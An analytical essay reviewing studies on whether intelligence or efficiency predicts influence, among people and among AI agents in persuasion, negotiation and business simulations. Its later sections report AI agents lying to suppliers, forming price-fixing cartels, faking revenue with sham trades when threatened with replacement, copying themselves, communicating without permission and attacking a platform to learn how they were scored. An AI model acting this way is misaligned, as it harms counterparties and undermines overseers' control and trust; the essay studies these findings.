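*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested in a statement that luck and social background probably play a large part in who earns the most.

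The plateau may be specific to these data. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used similar Finnish records and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. He couldn't explain why Finland differed from Sweden. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found no plateau in either country. Adams and colleagues also found that pay kept rising with the three traits among Swedish chief executives.

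Terviö and his co-authors found that some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). So a very low score rules out top earnings much more reliably than a high score secures them. A single correlation for the whole population would not show this difference.

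### Does intelligence matter more for groups?

Patel argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel thinks this is because intelligent people benefit those around them, for example by cooperating and saving more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

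Averaging could produce the difference between the two correlations, so that difference is poor evidence for this explanation. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and income is 0.3 for individuals, and nobody's intelligence affects anyone else's income. Averaging over a group of 1,000 people cancels out most of the good and bad luck. If the average IQs of such groups have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the correlation between a group's average IQ and its average income will be about 0.95, provided the groups don't differ in other ways that affect income.

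If intelligence has wider benefits, an extra point of average IQ should raise a country's income by more than an extra point raises one person's. Jones argues that it does, but the cross-country test data are disputed. Many of the figures come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who critics say relied on small, unrepresentative samples and filled gaps with figures from neighbouring countries.

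Causation could also run the other way, because rich countries can afford better schools and health care, which may raise test scores. National averages can change quickly. In Terviö's data, the average Finnish conscript's score rose by about 0.4 standard deviations between men born in 1962 and those born in the mid-1970s, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

Patel's mechanism is still plausible, because inventions spread and a factory needs more than one clever engineer. But Trevithick's poverty shows that people whose intelligence strengthens a group may gain little power themselves.

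Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, without any single AI system outthinking everyone. A reader of the essay replied that thousands of nearly identical AI copies could pursue the same goals, each combining a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social understanding. How much power they would gain depends on how many copies the available compute can run and how well they coordinate.

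### Brains that all use the same power

Human brains all run on about 20 watts, so the studies of people compare different levels of ability at an almost constant energy use for thinking. As in any comparison at equal resources, the results can't separate raw capability from efficiency.

AI systems can differ in energy use by a factor of thousands. The human data cannot show whether a system that uses 1,000 times as much energy as its rival to get slightly better results would gain more influence or less.

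People also differ much less in intelligence than AI systems might, which is range restriction again on a larger scale. One reader of Dwarkesh's blog suggested that a better comparison for superintelligence would be humans and lions. Any differences in intelligence among lions may have little effect on which lion leads a pride, but the difference between lions and people is a large part of why people can keep lions in zoos. The effect of intelligence could therefore be much larger across AI systems than across people.

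The link between intelligence and power could also be weaker for AI systems, because they may lack advantages that people with high scores have. Those people can own property, vote and stand for election, and others are used to taking orders from humans.

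## What has predicted influence in tests of AI systems?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change people's views on 707 political issues, in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The study compared the final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

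| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned to predict text. Persuasion rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain the same 3.5 points. The researchers found a reliable link between compute and persuasion only among open models that they had trained to chat in the same way, not among models that companies had trained further by their own methods.

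When a scoring model picked the most promising reply at each turn, the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had taken roughly 50 times as much compute to train. But the scoring model was itself a version of GPT-4o, and Llama had to write a dozen replies for every one it sent, so the whole system was much less efficient than the Llama model alone.

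Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, it made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

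### Persuasion at human speed

People are a useful comparison because they write so slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive. Coaching from the AI that had outperformed them didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

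The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This is good evidence that one kind of efficiency, output per second, can produce influence. But the AI became more persuasive by writing more, and its extra words added less than its first ones. On average, the restricted AI moved people about 10 points with 350 words per conversation, and the unrestricted one moved them about 14 points with 1,900. The restricted AI was therefore less persuasive even though it was almost four times as efficient per word.

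Claude Opus 4.6 was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money. Each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to Claude and 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI systems' effect on political attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

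Hackenburg and colleagues caution that persuasive skill doesn't bring unlimited reach, and that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. A chatbot that moves 10,000 people by 14 points has less total effect than a leaflet that moves a million people by 1 point, so a poor writer with a large postage budget could have more influence than a persuasive chatbot.

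### One model, many negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between negotiating agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they did not differ in size or training. The 253 participants wrote the agents' instructions, and the agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer.

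Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals. When both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less and dominant ones got more.

These results are compatible because agents earn little when a negotiation fails. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and gets 50 points per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal 60% of the time and gets 60 points per deal. If agents get nothing when they fail to reach a deal, the warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 36.

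The participants wrote their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other respects. The winning entry combined standard advice on preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to AI. Every agent used the same underlying model, so no score of that model could have predicted the winner, though a test of each agent with its instructions might have.

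### Running a business

Money helps with many goals, so running a business is a fairly direct test of the capacity to gain power. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Running the models cost $810, $104 and $476, respectively.

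Sol was the most efficient, ending with $139 for every dollar of fees. Opus ended with $19.40 per dollar and Astra with $19.15, so Astra ranks last on this measure even though it made the most money. After subtracting fees, Astra would still lead Sol by $14,705 to $14,324, but that gap is smaller than the uncertainty of about $1,000 that Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives for Astra's average.

A more efficient model can also earn more. Sol earned more than Opus at less than a quarter of the cost, and it won three of four games against Opus and Grok 4.7 at the same location.

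*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply chain with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each tested model ran one roaster for 90 simulated days, while copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The last column divides each model's income by its fees.

| Model | Net income | Fees | Income per dollar of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $41.90 | $380 |
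| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $116.10 | $124 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $155.90 | $36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $34.20 | $147 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $59.70 | $60 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $37.90 | $70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $2.10 | $1,177 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $20.10 | −$10 |

DeepSeek ranks first by the ratio and seventh by income. A simple rule-based program did better than DeepSeek, earning $3,163 with no fees, so its ratio would be infinite.

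A rank correlation shows how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. The correlation between income and income per dollar is only 0.29, even though income is part of both. The correlation between income and fees is 0.71, so the models that cost more to run tended to earn more. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, and there are clear exceptions. For example, Opus cost almost four times as much as Sonnet but earned about a third as much.

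The two leading models sold their coffee at the highest prices. Sonnet also offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking prices, compared with 2–9% less for the other models. Sugiura and colleagues note that Sonnet's lead was largely money transferred from the farms, which had only two roasters to sell to. Part of Sonnet's income therefore came from its market position. Every tested model had the same position, but not all of them exploited it.

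More reasoning usually raised earnings, too. Six of the eight models earned less at their lowest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra also cost more to run at that setting, because it stopped writing scripts to automate its trading and typed every command separately.

### Learning whom to trust

Chollet's kind of efficiency, learning from little experience, should help a business that deals with unreliable partners. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each of 12 models a simulated start-up with $200,000. About a third of the available work came from clients who secretly increased the workload after the start-up accepted a job, making the deadline almost impossible to meet. The models could identify these clients only from their own failed jobs, and they could see only the last 20 turns of their history, plus any notes they had taken.

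Note-taking was the best predictor of success. Half of the models accepted bad clients' jobs more often than random choice would have, and these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Learning from a few failures mattered here, but a model that didn't write down what it learned would soon lose it. As in the ARC games, how well a model learns is hard to separate from how well it uses its memory.

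GLM-5, the cheapest successful model, finished with an average of $1.21 million, nearly as much as the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged $1.27 million at eleven times the running cost. Anyone who wanted to run many such start-ups would probably prefer GLM-5. In another simulation, *RetailBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the only models to keep a shop open for all 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with the higher net worth and used about a third as many tokens, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro sold more goods. The *RetailBench* figures come from each model's best run, so they may be a poor guide to typical runs.

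The best model in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated shop that trades across borders, still fell well short of strategies designed by people.

### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, with poor results so far. A Gemini agent called Mona began running a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May Mona had spent over $16,000 and taken only $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu, apparently because it forgot its earlier orders.

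Mona did well at tasks it could do by filling in forms and writing messages, such as arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and getting a permit for outdoor seating. It could do these things because Andon Labs had given it money and the authority to act for a company. A more intelligent agent with neither could not have opened the café.

An AI manager can have less authority over people than it appears to. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The shop was losing money, according to a report linked in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

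### Does a better agent seek more power?

In these business tests, agents are told to make money, so a high income shows a capacity to gain power but not a tendency to seek it. Evidence of that tendency has to come from what agents do beyond their instructions, or from the means they choose.

The training method may matter. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models pursued instrumental goals, such as copying themselves when asked only to make money. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning to solve problems, such as OpenAI's o1, did so more often than models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. But o1 also reasons at greater length and solves harder problems, so comparing finished models can't fully separate the effect of training from that of capability.

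Comparing models on Vending-Bench partly avoids this difficulty, because some agents with similar earnings behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol earned almost as much, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed price-fixing cartels in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers.

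Lying about a rival's price is dishonest, but it isn't necessarily an attempt to gain power. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan that comes closer, in which Claude Fable 5 would turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could control his supplies and dictate his prices. The model also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other simulations. Fable 5 may not have been an especially good earner, since its next version, Fable 5.1, made $5,422 on Vending-Bench, about half as much as Opus 5.

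Some restraint may reduce an agent's earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was less deceptive and less inclined to seek power than earlier Claude models, but also earned less. But Astra's results show that an honest agent can still come first, and the new training might have reduced Opus 4.8's business skill for reasons unrelated to its restraint.

### What changes an agent's conduct

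The same agent can behave differently when its situation changes. In CoffeeBench's ordinary runs, where the agents' only goal was to maximise income, no tested model messaged the rival roaster. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that their boards would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days.

GPT-6 Astra responded by proposing that the rivals sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Both firms could then record $30,000 in revenue without gaining anything of value. Such trades happened in all three runs when another copy of Astra ran the rival firm, in all three with Kimi, and in two of three with Gemini. None happened with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which faced the same threat and refused.

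Astra and Sonnet were the two best earners, so skill doesn't explain why one proposed the scheme and the other rejected it. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. Such a sentence has no obvious effect on any measure of a model's efficiency.

Failure can also put pressure on agents. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), agents in a simulated economy often went bankrupt, and the need to recover losses could lead them to choose different tools, often harmful ones. This fits the simple model of a gamble for power, in which an agent is more likely to take a risk when it expects little from behaving normally. A less capable agent might therefore misbehave more often than a capable one because its business is doing worse.

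In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Most of these agents ran on an internal model that the investigators called "highly-persistent", and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The internal model has no public ARC-AGI-3 score. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Sol's score that month was about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's. Sol's low learning-efficiency score didn't prevent it from taking part, but a single incident can't establish a trend, especially when the main model involved has no public score.

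### Safe because it can't, or because it won't?

An agent might be harmless because it lacks the capacity to do serious damage or because it has no tendency to try. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

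If METR is right, capability was a better guide to this risk than anything researchers could measure about the models' tendencies. The reassurance also won't last long, because the time horizons METR measures have been growing quickly. A model with the same abilities that was cheaper to run would not undermine METR's reasoning as longer time horizons would, unless somebody used the savings to run enough extra copies to do something that fewer couldn't.

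This was a judgement by experts who weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. It also concerned catastrophic harm, and an agent far too weak to cause a catastrophe might still be able to defraud a supplier or win an argument about tax policy.

### Access that users grant

Users can give an agent power without making it more intelligent. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. In October, CNA reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

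Two copies of the same model have the same score on any test of the model itself, but a copy that can use somebody's email and bank card has much more power than one that can only answer questions. If ten million people each let a copy spend $50 without asking for approval, the copies could spend $500 million in total, and none of them would have had to outwit anyone.

As with efficient models on a million laptops, that sum counts as one agent's resources only if somebody can direct all the copies. Users can disconnect their accounts, and the company that runs the agents can change or stop them all, so the permissions would be most useful to someone who gained control of the company's systems.

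Compute efficiency could increase this kind of access indirectly, because a developer can offer an agent to more people if it is cheaper to run, and each new user may connect more accounts. But price is only one reason people adopt an agent. Meta already had an enormous audience for its other apps, which a small company with a more efficient model would lack. People also have to trust an agent before they let it spend their money, and they may withdraw permission after one bad purchase. To misuse its access, an agent would also need the skill to keep users, banks and its developer from noticing in time.
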